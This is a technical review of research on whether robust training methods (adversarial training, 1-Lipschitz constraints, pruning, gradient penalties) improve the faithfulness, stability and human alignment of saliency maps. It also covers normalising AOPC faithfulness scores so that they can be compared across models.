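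Serrurier and colleagues compared 1-Lipschitz networks with unconstrained ones on Fashion-MNIST, CelebA (photographs of celebrities), photographs of cats and dogs, and ImageNet. They measured the faithfulness correlation by replacing a fifth of each image at a time with black or random values. They measured instability as 1 minus the rank correlation between the explanation maps before and after small random changes to the image. The size of the gradients affects neither score directly.

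Each cell gives the unconstrained network's score before the slash and the 1-Lipschitz network's after it.

| | Fashion-MNIST | CelebA | Cats and dogs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Faithfulness, black fill** | | | | |
| Plain gradients | 0.034 / 0.246 | 0.082 / 0.325 | 0.079 / 0.121 | 0.049 / 0.147 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.134 / 0.543 | 0.125 / 0.400 | 0.027 / 0.037 | 0.023 / 0.057 |
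| Grad-CAM | 0.046 / 0.161 | 0.061 / 0.127 | 0.049 / 0.136 | 0.068 / 0.048 |
| **Faithfulness, random fill** | | | | |
| Plain gradients | −0.001 / 0.156 | 0.052 / 0.244 | 0.080 / 0.091 | 0.004 / 0.240 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.013 / −0.005 | 0.093 / 0.149 | 0.024 / 0.022 | 0.022 / 0.046 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 / 0.215 | 0.002 / 0.028 | 0.052 / 0.101 | 0.046 / 0.029 |
| **Instability (lower is better)** | | | | |
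| Plain gradients | 0.91 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.51 | 0.69 / 0.58 | 0.74 / 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.87 / 0.52 | 0.76 / 0.61 | 0.74 / 0.60 |

Across the study's five attribution methods, the 1-Lipschitz networks scored higher on faithfulness than the unconstrained networks in 35 of 40 comparisons. They also had lower instability in all 12 comparisons, which smaller gradients cannot explain. On each dataset, the 1-Lipschitz network's plain gradients were more faithful than the maps any method produced for the unconstrained network.

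The size of the gain depends heavily on what replaces the removed pixels. On Fashion-MNIST, the 1-Lipschitz network's Integrated Gradients maps score 0.543 when the pixels are replaced with black and −0.005 when they are replaced with random values. These maps use a black image as their baseline, so blacking out pixels favours them. On the two datasets of larger photographs, Integrated Gradients gains at most 0.034 with either replacement, close to what Moshe and colleagues found for VGG19.

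Serrurier and colleagues also claim that plain gradients and SmoothGrad are equivalent on a 1-Lipschitz network, because the distance between the two maps is tiny. The two methods' faithfulness scores on ImageNet with random fill contradict this, at 0.240 for plain gradients and 0.001 for SmoothGrad. If both maps have very small values, the distance between them can be tiny even when they highlight different pixels.

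The deletion and insertion results are less favourable to plain gradients. Serrurier and colleagues use these scores only to rank six attribution methods within each network. On CelebA, plain gradients rank second on deletion for the 1-Lipschitz network and first for the unconstrained one, but last on insertion for both.

Apart from the constraint, the 1-Lipschitz networks also have a different loss and activation function and no batch normalisation. Hesse and colleagues found that removing batch normalisation raises explanation scores by itself. On ImageNet, the 1-Lipschitz network's accuracy was 67%, compared with 75% for the unconstrained network. The CelebA scores are for the label "moustache". The 1-Lipschitz network detected 86% of moustaches, compared with 47% for the unconstrained network, but it also wrongly detected one in 24% of the faces without a moustache, compared with 1%.

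BlockMNIST allows a check that doesn't depend on a fill, because the informative half of each picture is known. For a 1-Lipschitz network, fewer than 1% of the top 5% of pixels lay in the uninformative block. Shah and colleagues reported 42.5% for a standard network and below 1% for an adversarially trained one. Among the top 30% of pixels, the shares were 33% for the 1-Lipschitz network, 30% for the adversarially trained one and 48% for the standard one. So the 1-Lipschitz constraint prevents feature leakage about as well as adversarial training does, but the constrained network takes three to six times as long to train as an unconstrained one.

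### Do retrained networks give the same explanation?

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) tested 1-Lipschitz networks in *How Good is your Explanation?*. They argue that faithfulness is not enough to make an explanation good, because a map can faithfully describe a network that has learned nothing useful. When they added noise to a network's weights or trained it on partly wrong labels, the faithfulness scores of its explanations hardly changed.

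They instead train five networks, each on a different four-fifths of the data. For each image, they compare the map from the network that was not trained on it with the maps from the four that were. The distance between two maps is 1 minus the absolute value of their rank correlation. A distance goes into the set $\mathcal{S}^=$ if both networks classify the image correctly, and into $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$ if only one does.

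Generalisability rewards small distances between networks that are both right:

$$\mathrm{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1 + \operatorname{mean}(\mathcal{S}^=)}$$

An average distance of 0.5 gives a score of 0.67. Consistency measures how well a threshold $\gamma$ separates the two sets:

$$\mathrm{ReCo} = \max_\gamma\; \big[P(\mathcal{S}^= \mid d \le \gamma) + P(\mathcal{S}^{\neq} \mid d > \gamma) - 1\big]$$

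The first term is the share of distances $d$ up to the threshold that come from $\mathcal{S}^=$, and the second is the share of larger distances that come from $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$. A score of 1 means the maps are always similar when both networks are right and always different when only one is right.

| Consistency (ReCo) on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.15 | 0.81 |
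| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |

The gains are large for gradient-based methods and RISE, small for Grad-CAM and negative for its variant Grad-CAM++. Generalisability also improved for every method except Grad-CAM++. Both kinds of network were about 78% accurate, but the 1-Lipschitz network had only three convolutional layers. Training a smaller network may lead to similar solutions more often, whatever the network's slope, so a fair test would also need an unconstrained network of the same size.

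### Choosing which gradients to penalise

Gong and colleagues use the link between attacks and gradient penalties to design new kinds of adversarial training. Instead of a fixed budget, they give the attacker a cost $h(\delta)$ for each change $\delta$. To a first approximation,

$$\max_\delta\big[L(x+\delta) - h(\delta)\big] \approx L(x) + h^*(\nabla_x L), \qquad h^*(g) = \max_\delta\big[\langle g, \delta\rangle - h(\delta)\big]$$

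The experimenter sets the penalty $h^*$ on the gradient by choosing how much to deduct from the attacker's objective for each change to the input. In one version, the attacker can change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon_1$ with no deduction, and a larger change leads to a deduction of $(|\delta_i| - \varepsilon_1)^2/(4\varepsilon_2)$. The resulting penalty is $\varepsilon_1\|g\|_1 + \varepsilon_2\|g\|_2^2$, which statisticians call the elastic net. The $L_1$ term makes the gradient sparse, and the squared term should make the choice of pixels steadier.

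On ImageNette, all six elastic-net settings gave better maps than standard training. They scored between 2.11 and 3.24 points on DiffROAR, the retraining score of Shah and colleagues, compared with 1.81 for standard training. Their Gini index was between 54% and 62%, compared with 47%, and accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points. But ordinary $L_\infty$ training with a small budget reached a DiffROAR score of 2.95 with no loss of accuracy, so the elastic net adds at most 0.3 points to that. When the budget applied to patches of pixels instead, the smallest budget raised DiffROAR to 2.57, while the two larger ones lowered it below the standard network's score.

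The elastic net's squared term seems to make maps more consistent between networks, as its designers intended. Gong and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting points, after exchanging a tenth of the training images for test images. Adversarial training made the two networks' maps more alike, and the elastic net did so most. The experiment also confirmed a weakness of structural similarity (SSIM), which was high for artificially sparsified SmoothGrad maps even though their brightest regions did not coincide.

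A regulariser can also target the explanation itself. Gong and colleagues trained a bird classifier with a heavier gradient penalty on pixels that experts had not looked at. As the penalty grew, the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the saliency map and in the gaze map rose from 33% to 51%, and accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. The training optimises this overlap almost directly, so the gain shows that the method works but is only weak evidence that it improves explanations in general.

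*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains vision transformers to keep their explanations consistent under geometric changes to the image, such as horizontal flipping. The explanations' stability score nearly doubled on ViT-B/16, to 0.27, and rose by about half on the larger ViT-L/16, to 0.23, while accuracy fell slightly. The explanation maps also localised objects better, most clearly when they came from the attribution method used in training. With a gradient-based method, only part of the gain remained.

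### Removing connections

Pruning deletes the connections that matter least, usually those with the smallest weights. A network with fewer connections might also depend on fewer pixels. *Smaller is Better* tests this by comparing standard, adversarially trained and pruned networks on American and German traffic signs, and concludes that pruning makes explanation maps sparser and more faithful.

The sparsity scores do not support the first part. In VGG-16 networks pruned after training, the Gini index stayed within 0.01 of the standard network's. Pruning before training lowered it by up to 0.25. The paper acknowledges that the index shows no real gain and relies on pictures in which the pruned networks' maps follow the signs' outlines more clearly.

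The paper measures faithfulness with ROAD, plotting accuracy as the highest-scored pixels are removed. On the American signs, accuracy fell faster for most of the pruned VGG-16 networks than for the standard and adversarially trained ones. On the German signs, the curves of the pruned and standard networks overlapped.

In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) found that pruning can improve explanation scores on ImageNette. They pruned a ResNet-18 in rounds, each time resetting the remaining weights to their initial values and retraining. Accuracy stayed at 84% even with 70% of the weights removed, so differences in accuracy are unlikely to explain the results. The Gini index peaked with about 10% of the weights removed for plain gradients and 20% for Integrated Gradients. The ROAD score peaked at 20% for plain gradients, but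 for Integrated Gradients it improved only beyond 30% and was best at 50% to 70%, where the maps looked noisier again. The best amount of pruning therefore depends on the attribution method and the score.

### Which effects recur?

Sparsity is higher after $L_\infty$ adversarial training in most architectures, but the size of the increase varies widely. The table shows the change in the Gini index compared with standard training.

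| Comparison | Budget | Plain gradients | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshe and colleagues, PreResNet10, ImageNette | 0.03 | – | +0.05 |
| Moshe and colleagues, VGG19, ImageNette | 0.02 | – | +0.06 |
| Gong and colleagues, EfficientNet, ImageNette | 0.01 to 0.10 | +0.10 to +0.19 | – |
| Bhusal and colleagues, ResNet-18, ImageNette | 0.004 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Bhusal and colleagues, ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | +0.19 | +0.10 |
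| *Smaller is Better*, VGG-16, German signs | 0.01 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| *Smaller is Better*, VGG-16, American signs | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The American traffic signs are the exception. *Smaller is Better* attributes the result to the images' low resolution, but the gains were among the largest on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels. A small budget does not explain it either, since an even smaller one raised the index on ImageNette.

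The gains are mostly for explanation methods that use the gradient with respect to the input pixels. The 1-Lipschitz networks' Grad-CAM maps were less faithful than the unconstrained network's on ImageNet, and their Grad-CAM++ maps were less consistent on CIFAR-10. Nourelahi and colleagues also found that adversarial training significantly improved localisation only for gradient-based methods.

Adversarial training improves faithfulness less consistently. In the main comparisons of two studies, it did so on a ResNet but not on a VGG network. Moshe and colleagues found a large gain on PreResNet10 and a loss on VGG19. In *Smaller is Better*, the faster fall in accuracy after adversarial training, mentioned earlier, appeared on ResNet-18 but not on VGG-16 with a budget of 0.01. Architecture alone may not explain the difference, because Shah and colleagues found a clear gain in DiffROAR on VGG11.

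The strength of the training may explain more. Adversarial training lowered the ResNets' accuracy much more, from 97% to 79% and from 98% to 84%, while the VGG networks lost about 2 points at most. When *Smaller is Better* raised the budget for VGG-16 to 0.1, accuracy on the American signs fell from 97% to 93%, and the paper reports some improvement in faithfulness. A network that has lost a lot of accuracy is probably also less confident, so removing pixels changes its output more easily. The NsLoss experiments fit this explanation, because the faithfulness estimate on PreResNet10 rose steadily as a stronger penalty lowered the accuracy. Architecture still seems to matter, since with NsLoss and an accuracy of 0.93, the faithfulness estimate was 0.15 on PreResNet10 and −0.076 on VGG19.

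## Do people judge the explanations of robust networks to be better?

People who rate saliency maps prefer those of adversarially trained networks. This shows that the maps are more plausible, but raters cannot tell whether a map is faithful. Two other kinds of human evidence rely less on opinion. Agreement scores compare a map with the parts of a picture that people look at or mark as important, and task-based tests measure whether an explanation helps people do something, such as predict a network's output. Both provide weaker evidence that adversarial training improves explanations. It made no difference to agreement in a comparison on ImageNet, and in a large task-based study it improved only one of two kinds of explanation.

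### Ratings of maps

Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students, all with at least a year's experience in computer vision, to rate plain-gradient maps for 20 random test images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, the students saw maps from three networks: one with standard training, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training and the smoothing block. The maps appeared in random order, and the students did not know which network had produced each one.

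Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the explanation gave enough information to understand the decision (sufficiency) and that it made them trust the classification (trust). At the end, they saw the three maps side by side and chose the most comprehensible one.

| | Standard | Adversarial | Smoothed adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (mean) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (mean) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
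| Share of students who preferred it | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Adversarial training raised the ratings for both sufficiency and trust by about one point. Smoothing added another 0.34 points for sufficiency but only 0.06 for trust. The midpoint of the scale is 3, so even the best maps received only weak agreement.

The paper gives extremely small p-values for all these differences, but they are hard to interpret. The test statistics and p-values for the comparison of all three networks correspond to 840 ratings per question, whereas 65 students rating 60 maps each would have produced 3,900, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The one-point gain is probably real, since it is at least as large as the typical spread of the ratings, but a difference of 0.06 hardly matters even if it is statistically significant.

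The experiment did not test faithfulness, because the students could not check a map against the network. A drawing of the object's edges, made without any network, might have scored just as well. The students' comments suggest that they compared the maps with the objects. They criticised the adversarially trained networks' maps for missing structure around the object, and praised the smoothed networks' maps for matching it better. But if a network ignores that structure, a faithful map should leave it out. On these two datasets, adversarial training greatly raised the ratings but hardly changed the ROAD scores of plain gradients, which measure faithfulness.

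Students trusted the adversarially trained networks' classifications more than the standard networks', even though the adversarially trained networks made about twice as many errors on unaltered images. A helpful explanation should raise trust in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones. Testing this would require comparing the trust ratings for correct and incorrect predictions.

### Agreement with the parts people mark

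Serrurier and colleagues compared the gradient maps of their 1-Lipschitz networks with ClickMe, a dataset that records which parts of about 200,000 ImageNet pictures people consider important. If $e(x)$ is the saliency map for picture $x$, $h(x)$ the human importance map and $\rho$ the rank correlation, the score is

$$\text{Alignment} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_x\,\rho\big(e(x),\,h(x)\big)}{\rho_{\text{human}}}$$

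The denominator is the average correlation between different people's maps, so a score of 1 means that the network's maps match people's maps as well as people's maps match each other.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Swin (a vision transformer) | 85.2 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.0 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 74.8 | 0.33 |
| VGG-16 | 71.3 | 0.35 |
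| ResNet-50, harmonized | 77.0 | 0.44 |
| 1-Lipschitz | 67.0 | 0.54 |
| 1-Lipschitz, larger version | 70.0 | 0.57 |

The 1-Lipschitz networks had the highest scores, even though the harmonized ResNet-50 was trained specifically to match human importance maps. The 1-Lipschitz networks are less accurate than the ResNets, but low accuracy alone doesn't explain their high scores, because the larger 1-Lipschitz network is both more accurate and better aligned than the smaller one.

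Adversarial training did not change the score. This is surprising, because Nourelahi and colleagues found that it made a ResNet-50's gradient maps much better at locating objects within human-drawn boxes. Weaker training may explain the difference. The adversarially trained network in this table lost only about 1 percentage point of accuracy, compared with 20 for theirs, so its perturbation budget was probably much smaller.

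Smoothness may explain part of the 1-Lipschitz networks' advantage. People tend to mark whole regions, so a noisy gradient map will correlate poorly with their marks even if its highest scores are in the right area. Coarser gradient maps also did better in the Pointing Game. Blurring the standard ResNet-50's maps and scoring them again would show how much smoothness matters. A fixed blob in the centre of every picture would be another useful baseline, since people often mark the centre when the object is there.

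### Tasks that people perform

Ross and Doshi-Velez ran a pilot study with 11 people in which the networks differed only in how they were trained. The participants saw digits that an attack had altered until a network misclassified them as a different, chosen digit. Without knowing the original label, they named the two labels they thought a reasonable classifier would most likely give.

| | Standard | Defensive distillation | Gradient penalty |
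|---|---|---|---|
| **Handwritten digits** | | | |
| People's first choice matched the network's error | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| People found the error reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| **House numbers** | | | |
| People's first choice matched the network's error | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| People found the error reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

People shared or accepted the errors of the gradient-penalised network most often, but the number they found unreasonable was not quite significantly lower than for the standard network ($p$ = 0.07 and 0.08). An error also counted as reasonable if a participant could not recognise the picture, so an attack that ruined the picture would have improved the result. The attacks may have changed the pictures more for the gradient-penalised network, because it was harder to fool. The study included no adversarially trained network and tested altered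 images, not saliency maps.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people understand single units in nine networks, including an adversarially trained one. A unit is usually one feature map averaged over the picture. Participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activates it more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The study used 84 random units from each network, with 30 participants per unit.

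The reference images were either photographs or feature visualisations, synthetic images made by starting from noise and following the gradient to raise the unit's activation. With photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. With feature visualisations, people did significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one, and better than on any other network except GoogLeNet. Photographs were still far more helpful, even for the robust network.

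Adversarial training therefore seems to make the synthetic images more readable without making the units much easier to understand. Zimmermann and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so it could have missed a small benefit with photographs.

The task was also as easy as possible, since the two new photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least. When the researchers chose slightly less extreme photographs for the standard ResNet-50, accuracy with feature visualisations fell almost to chance. They did not repeat this harder test with the robust network, so its advantage may not extend to more typical images.

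Differences in accuracy could distort such comparisons too. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a model of image similarity, which made it possible to test 835 networks. The model's average scores for networks had a correlation of 0.98 with people's scores. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have less interpretable units (a correlation of about −0.5). Robust networks are usually less accurate than standard ones, so they might score higher for that reason. Comparing a robust network with a standard network of equal accuracy would reduce this problem.

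### An experiment that would test the maps

None of these experiments shows whether a robust network's saliency maps help people predict its output. Prediction experiments can be run on a large scale. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output, and then its output after a small change to the input. People did worse as the number of operations in the model increased. The study compared decision trees, logistic regression and neural networks, but did not compare different ways of training the same network.

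*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives a suitable score, which it calls explanation utility:

$$U = P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

To apply this to saliency maps, an experimenter could cover part of a picture and ask people which class the network will now predict. Some participants would first see the network's map for the intact picture, while others would see no map. The experimenter would do this for a standard and a robust network of similar accuracy, using pictures that each network sometimes misclassifies.

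The subtraction matters because one network may be easier to predict even without a map. Suppose people predict the standard network correctly 60% of the time without a map and 70% with one, and the robust network 75% of the time without a map and 80% with one. People predict the robust network better, but its maps add only 5 points, compared with 10 for the standard network's. The pilot study by Ross and Doshi-Velez suggests that a difference without maps is plausible, since people shared more of the gradient-penalised network's errors even when they saw no explanation.

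A third group of participants should see the other network's map. If this helps them just as much, the maps probably help by drawing attention to the object, not by revealing how the particular network works.

### Should a good map agree with people?

Serrurier and colleagues treat agreement with people as evidence that a network uses meaningful features. They argue that the high alignment of 1-Lipschitz networks indicates that these networks rely less on spurious correlations, such as a background that often appears with an object. If they are right, agreement is desirable, because a network that relies on the background can fail when the background changes.

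The opposing view is that a faithful map of a network that uses strange features should look strange. For example, if a map of the text classifier that relied on the word "Posting" had highlighted religious words instead, it would have seemed more sensible to readers but hidden the fault. Serrurier and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which they call confirmation bias. In the EvalAttAI results, too, plausible maps were not consistently more faithful.

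What agreement shows about a network depends on whether the map is faithful:

| | The network uses the object | The network uses the background |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful map | Agrees with people | Disagrees with people |
| Map that always outlines the object | Agrees with people | Agrees with people |

People may approve of a map that always outlines the object, even if the network uses the background, so their approval cannot establish that a map is faithful. Once other tests have established that it is, approval can help to show whether the network relies on sensible features, such as the object rather than the background.

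Plain gradients measure only how the output responds to tiny changes in the picture. The 1-Lipschitz network's score of 0.54 is therefore evidence that its output is more sensitive to the parts people consider important, but weaker evidence that it needs those parts to recognise the object.

Researchers could test this without saliency maps. They could cover the parts of each image that people marked in ClickMe, then cover unmarked parts of the same size, and compare how much accuracy each network loses in the two cases. If Serrurier and colleagues are right, covering the marked parts should reduce accuracy far more than covering the unmarked parts, and this difference should be larger for the 1-Lipschitz network than for a standard one.

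The same test would help explain Swin's alignment of 0.03. Swin may recognise objects by features that people ignore, in which case covering the marked parts should do little extra damage. If covering them does much more damage, Swin uses the same parts of the picture as people, but its gradient maps don't show this.

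## How can explanation scores be made comparable between networks?

The best and worst faithfulness scores that any explanation could get differ between networks. One remedy is to find these limits for each network and express every score as a position between them. This corrects for differences in the networks' confidence and in how many features they use. However, finding the limits takes a lot of computation for images, and other faithfulness metrics may still rank the same explanations differently. A fair comparison also depends on how the experimenter chooses the networks, images and attribution methods.

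### Perfect explanations with unequal scores

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, examine two scores based on the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). The experimenter removes the $N$ features of an input $x$ one at a time, in an order $r$, and averages the fall in the output $f$:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}(f,x,r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus r_{1:i}})\big]$$

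Here $x_{\setminus r_{1:i}}$ is the input without the first $i$ features in the order. Comprehensiveness is the AOPC when removal starts with the highest-scored features. A higher value is better, because removing important features should lower the output quickly. Sufficiency is the AOPC when removal starts with the lowest-scored features. A lower value is better, because the output should stay high while the important features remain.

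Two linear models with four features show how these scores depend on the model:

$$f_1(x) = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$
$$f_2(x) = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

When all four features equal 1, both models output 1, and each model's weights are a perfectly faithful explanation of it. Removing the features of $f_1$ from most to least important lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so comprehensiveness is 0.75. For $f_2$ the falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, so it is 0.90. The second model scores higher only because it relies mainly on one feature. Its sufficiency is also better, at 0.35 compared with 0.50. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few features may be desirable, but argue for measuring it separately, using entropy.

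How a model combines its features also matters. Let $f_3 = 0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4)$, where each pair contributes if at least one of its features is present. Let $f_4$ be the same model with "and" in place of "or", so that a pair contributes only if both features are present. Trying every order of removal gives the limits for each model.

| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
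|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, weights spread out | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $f_2$, one dominant weight | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $f_3$, "or" | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| $f_4$, "and" | 0.65 | 0.925 |

Even the worst explanation of $f_4$ has a higher comprehensiveness than the best explanation of $f_3$.

Normalised AOPC places each score between the limits for that model and input:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

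This is the formula in the paper's algorithm. The paper's printed equation instead subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would give a perfect explanation a comprehensiveness of 0. With the correct formula, the perfect explanations of $f_1$ and $f_2$ both have a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.

Normalisation can also reverse a comparison. Suppose an attribution method swaps the two most important features in both linear models. Comprehensiveness is then 0.725 for $f_1$ and 0.775 for $f_2$, so the explanation of $f_2$ looks better. After normalisation the scores are 0.90 and 0.77, so the explanation of $f_2$ is now the worse one. This makes sense, because it ranks a weight of 0.2 above a weight of 0.7, while the explanation of $f_1$ only ranks 0.3 above 0.4.

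Differences in confidence affect comprehensiveness in the opposite way to the deletion score. Comprehensiveness is the initial probability minus the area under the deletion curve. In the earlier example of two equally good maps, the deletion scores favoured the less confident robust network, but the comprehensiveness scores favour the standard network, with 0.801 for the standard network (confidence 0.89) and 0.504 for the robust one (confidence 0.56). If the two networks' probabilities differ only by a constant factor, their limits differ by the same factor and the normalised scores are equal.

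### Searching for the limits

The exact version of normalised AOPC scores all $N!$ orders of removal. Edin and colleagues used it only for texts of up to 12 words. For longer texts they used beam search, which builds the orders step by step:

1. Remove each feature on its own and record the fall in the output.
2. Keep the $B$ features with the largest falls, where $B$ is the beam size.
3. Extend each of these $B$ orders by every feature that it does not yet contain, and add the new fall to its total.
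4. Keep the $B$ orders with the largest totals, and repeat until the orders contain all the features.

A second search keeps the smallest totals to find the lower limit. Edin and colleagues choose $B$ by starting at 1 and doubling it until the limits change by no more than a chosen threshold.

A beam that is too small can miss the best order when features are redundant. In the "or" model, removing any single feature does not change the output, so all four are tied at the first step. If a search with $B=1$ starts with $x_3$, it continues with $x_4$ and gives an upper limit of 0.40 instead of 0.60. The estimated range is then too narrow, and normalised scores are too high, sometimes above 1. If this happens more often for one network than for another, the comparison is biased again.

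A beam size of 5 was enough on most of the datasets Edin and colleagues used, but models trained on AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, needed 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that several words must be removed together from those articles before the prediction changes, but they did not test this.

### How normalisation changed the rankings

Edin and colleagues applied eight attribution methods to twelve language models from a public collection. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. An explanation that scored 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second.

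They then compared the rankings before and after normalisation using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if every pair keeps its order and 0 if half of the pairs swap.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (reviews) | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
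| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI (pairs of sentences) | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News (news topics) | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation mostly changed the rankings of models and left the rankings of attribution methods nearly unchanged. For comprehensiveness on AG-News, about three in eight pairs of models switched order. Edin and colleagues call the pattern consistent across all datasets, but sufficiency on SNLI is an exception, where the order of the models did not change. The SNLI and AG-News results come from only three models each.

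The rankings of methods are so stable because, for a single text and model, the formula subtracts one constant and divides by another, which cannot change the order of the methods. The order can change only in the average over many texts, because normalisation gives more weight to texts with a narrow range. The results therefore support the usual practice of comparing attribution methods on one network without normalisation, but cast doubt on several earlier studies that compared language models without it.

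The effect was larger on short texts than on long ones. Edin and colleagues suggest that a model ignores most words in a long text, so most removals change nothing and the limits of different models move closer together. The same may apply to images, depending on how many pixels the networks ignore, and that number may differ between standard and robust networks.

Large differences between models remained after normalisation. With DecompX, the best attribution method in the study, normalised comprehensiveness on Yelp was 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, although both were trained on the same film reviews. The RoBERTa model scored low with all eight methods, possibly because most attribution methods assume that features act roughly independently, and this model may violate that assumption more than others do.

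The normalised score measures how close a given method comes to the best possible ranking for a given model. A low score could mean that the model is hard to explain, or that nobody has yet used a suitable method. If other methods also score low, the first explanation becomes more likely, but it is not proven.

### Cheaper corrections

A simpler correction is to divide comprehensiveness by the output for the intact input, as *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) does. This removes a constant difference in confidence, so the two equally good maps in the earlier example would both score 0.90. The two linear models would keep their scores of 0.75 and 0.90, because both output 1.

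In *Evaluate with the Inverse*, Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025) correct an explanation's score by subtracting the score it would get with its ranking reversed. This requires only two evaluations. For comprehensiveness, the corrected score is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. They designed the correction to show how an explanation compares with the alternatives for the same prediction, and it does this fairly well. In a test with ten features, they scored all 3,628,800 possible rankings, and the corrected score put about 85% of pairs in the same order as the original score. Subtracting the average score of random explanations instead required more than six random samples to do as well.

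But the difference still depends on the width of a model's range. The perfect explanations of $f_1$ and $f_2$ score 0.25 and 0.55, so this correction does not make scores comparable between networks.

Random explanations provide information that the limits do not. For both linear models, a random order has an average AOPC of 0.625, exactly halfway between the limits. For the "or" model the average is 0.417, or 0.33 after normalisation, and for the "and" model it is 0.833, or 0.67 after normalisation. A normalised score of 0.6 would therefore be well above chance for one model and below chance for the other. Using the random average in place of the lower limit solves this problem:

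$$\frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{random}}}$$

This score is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for the best possible one, whichever model it comes from.

### Limits for images

Beam search evaluates the network about $B N^2$ times, where $B$ is the beam size and $N$ is the number of features. For a text of 100 words and a beam size of 5, this took Edin and colleagues about a minute on one processor. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features, so the same search would need over 12 billion evaluations.

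Removing whole regions makes the search practical. With 100 regions per image, it takes about 50,000 evaluations, the same as for the text of 100 words. At that speed, 1,000 images would take about 17 hours for each network. With the 16 patches of Hesse and colleagues' deletion test, even the exact limits can be computed. There are only 65,536 sets of patches, and each needs only one evaluation because the AOPC of any order is an average over such sets. However, the scores no longer reflect how well a map ranks the pixels within a region.

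*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) estimates the area under an insertion curve from a random sample of its points. If the curve stays between 0 and 1, the paper's error bound implies that about 185 points give an estimate within 0.1 of the true area with 95% probability, however many pixels the image has. Sampling reduces the computation needed to score one ranking, but not the number of rankings to search.

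They also train a second network to produce rankings with a large insertion area, without changing the network that it explains. Such a ranking could stand in for the best possible one, but it might fall short of the true limit, and by different amounts for different networks.

Images with missing pixels still look unlike the training data after normalisation, because the search for the limits uses the same altered images. *Back to the Baseline* measured how unusual these images are for a network by comparing the activations they produce with those for ordinary images. Clearly unusual images accounted for about 80% of the insertion score but about 20% of the deletion score. The paper also proves that, even for a linear model, the choice of replacement values can determine which attribution methods do best on deletion. Integrated Gradients and RISE are among the best when zeros replace the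 pixels, whereas plain gradients and SmoothGrad are best when uniform noise is added to them.

A comparison of networks can mislead because a replacement may be neutral for one network and meaningful for another. A simple check is to show each network an image containing only the replacement. The output should not favour any class, but *Back to the Baseline* found that most of the usual replacements led to confident predictions. The paper proposes generating a replacement image for each network, optimised so that the activations in its second-to-last layer are close to zero. This makes the replacement more neutral, but the networks then no longer see the same altered images. Running the comparison once with a shared replacement and once with a separate one for each network would show whether the choice affects the result.

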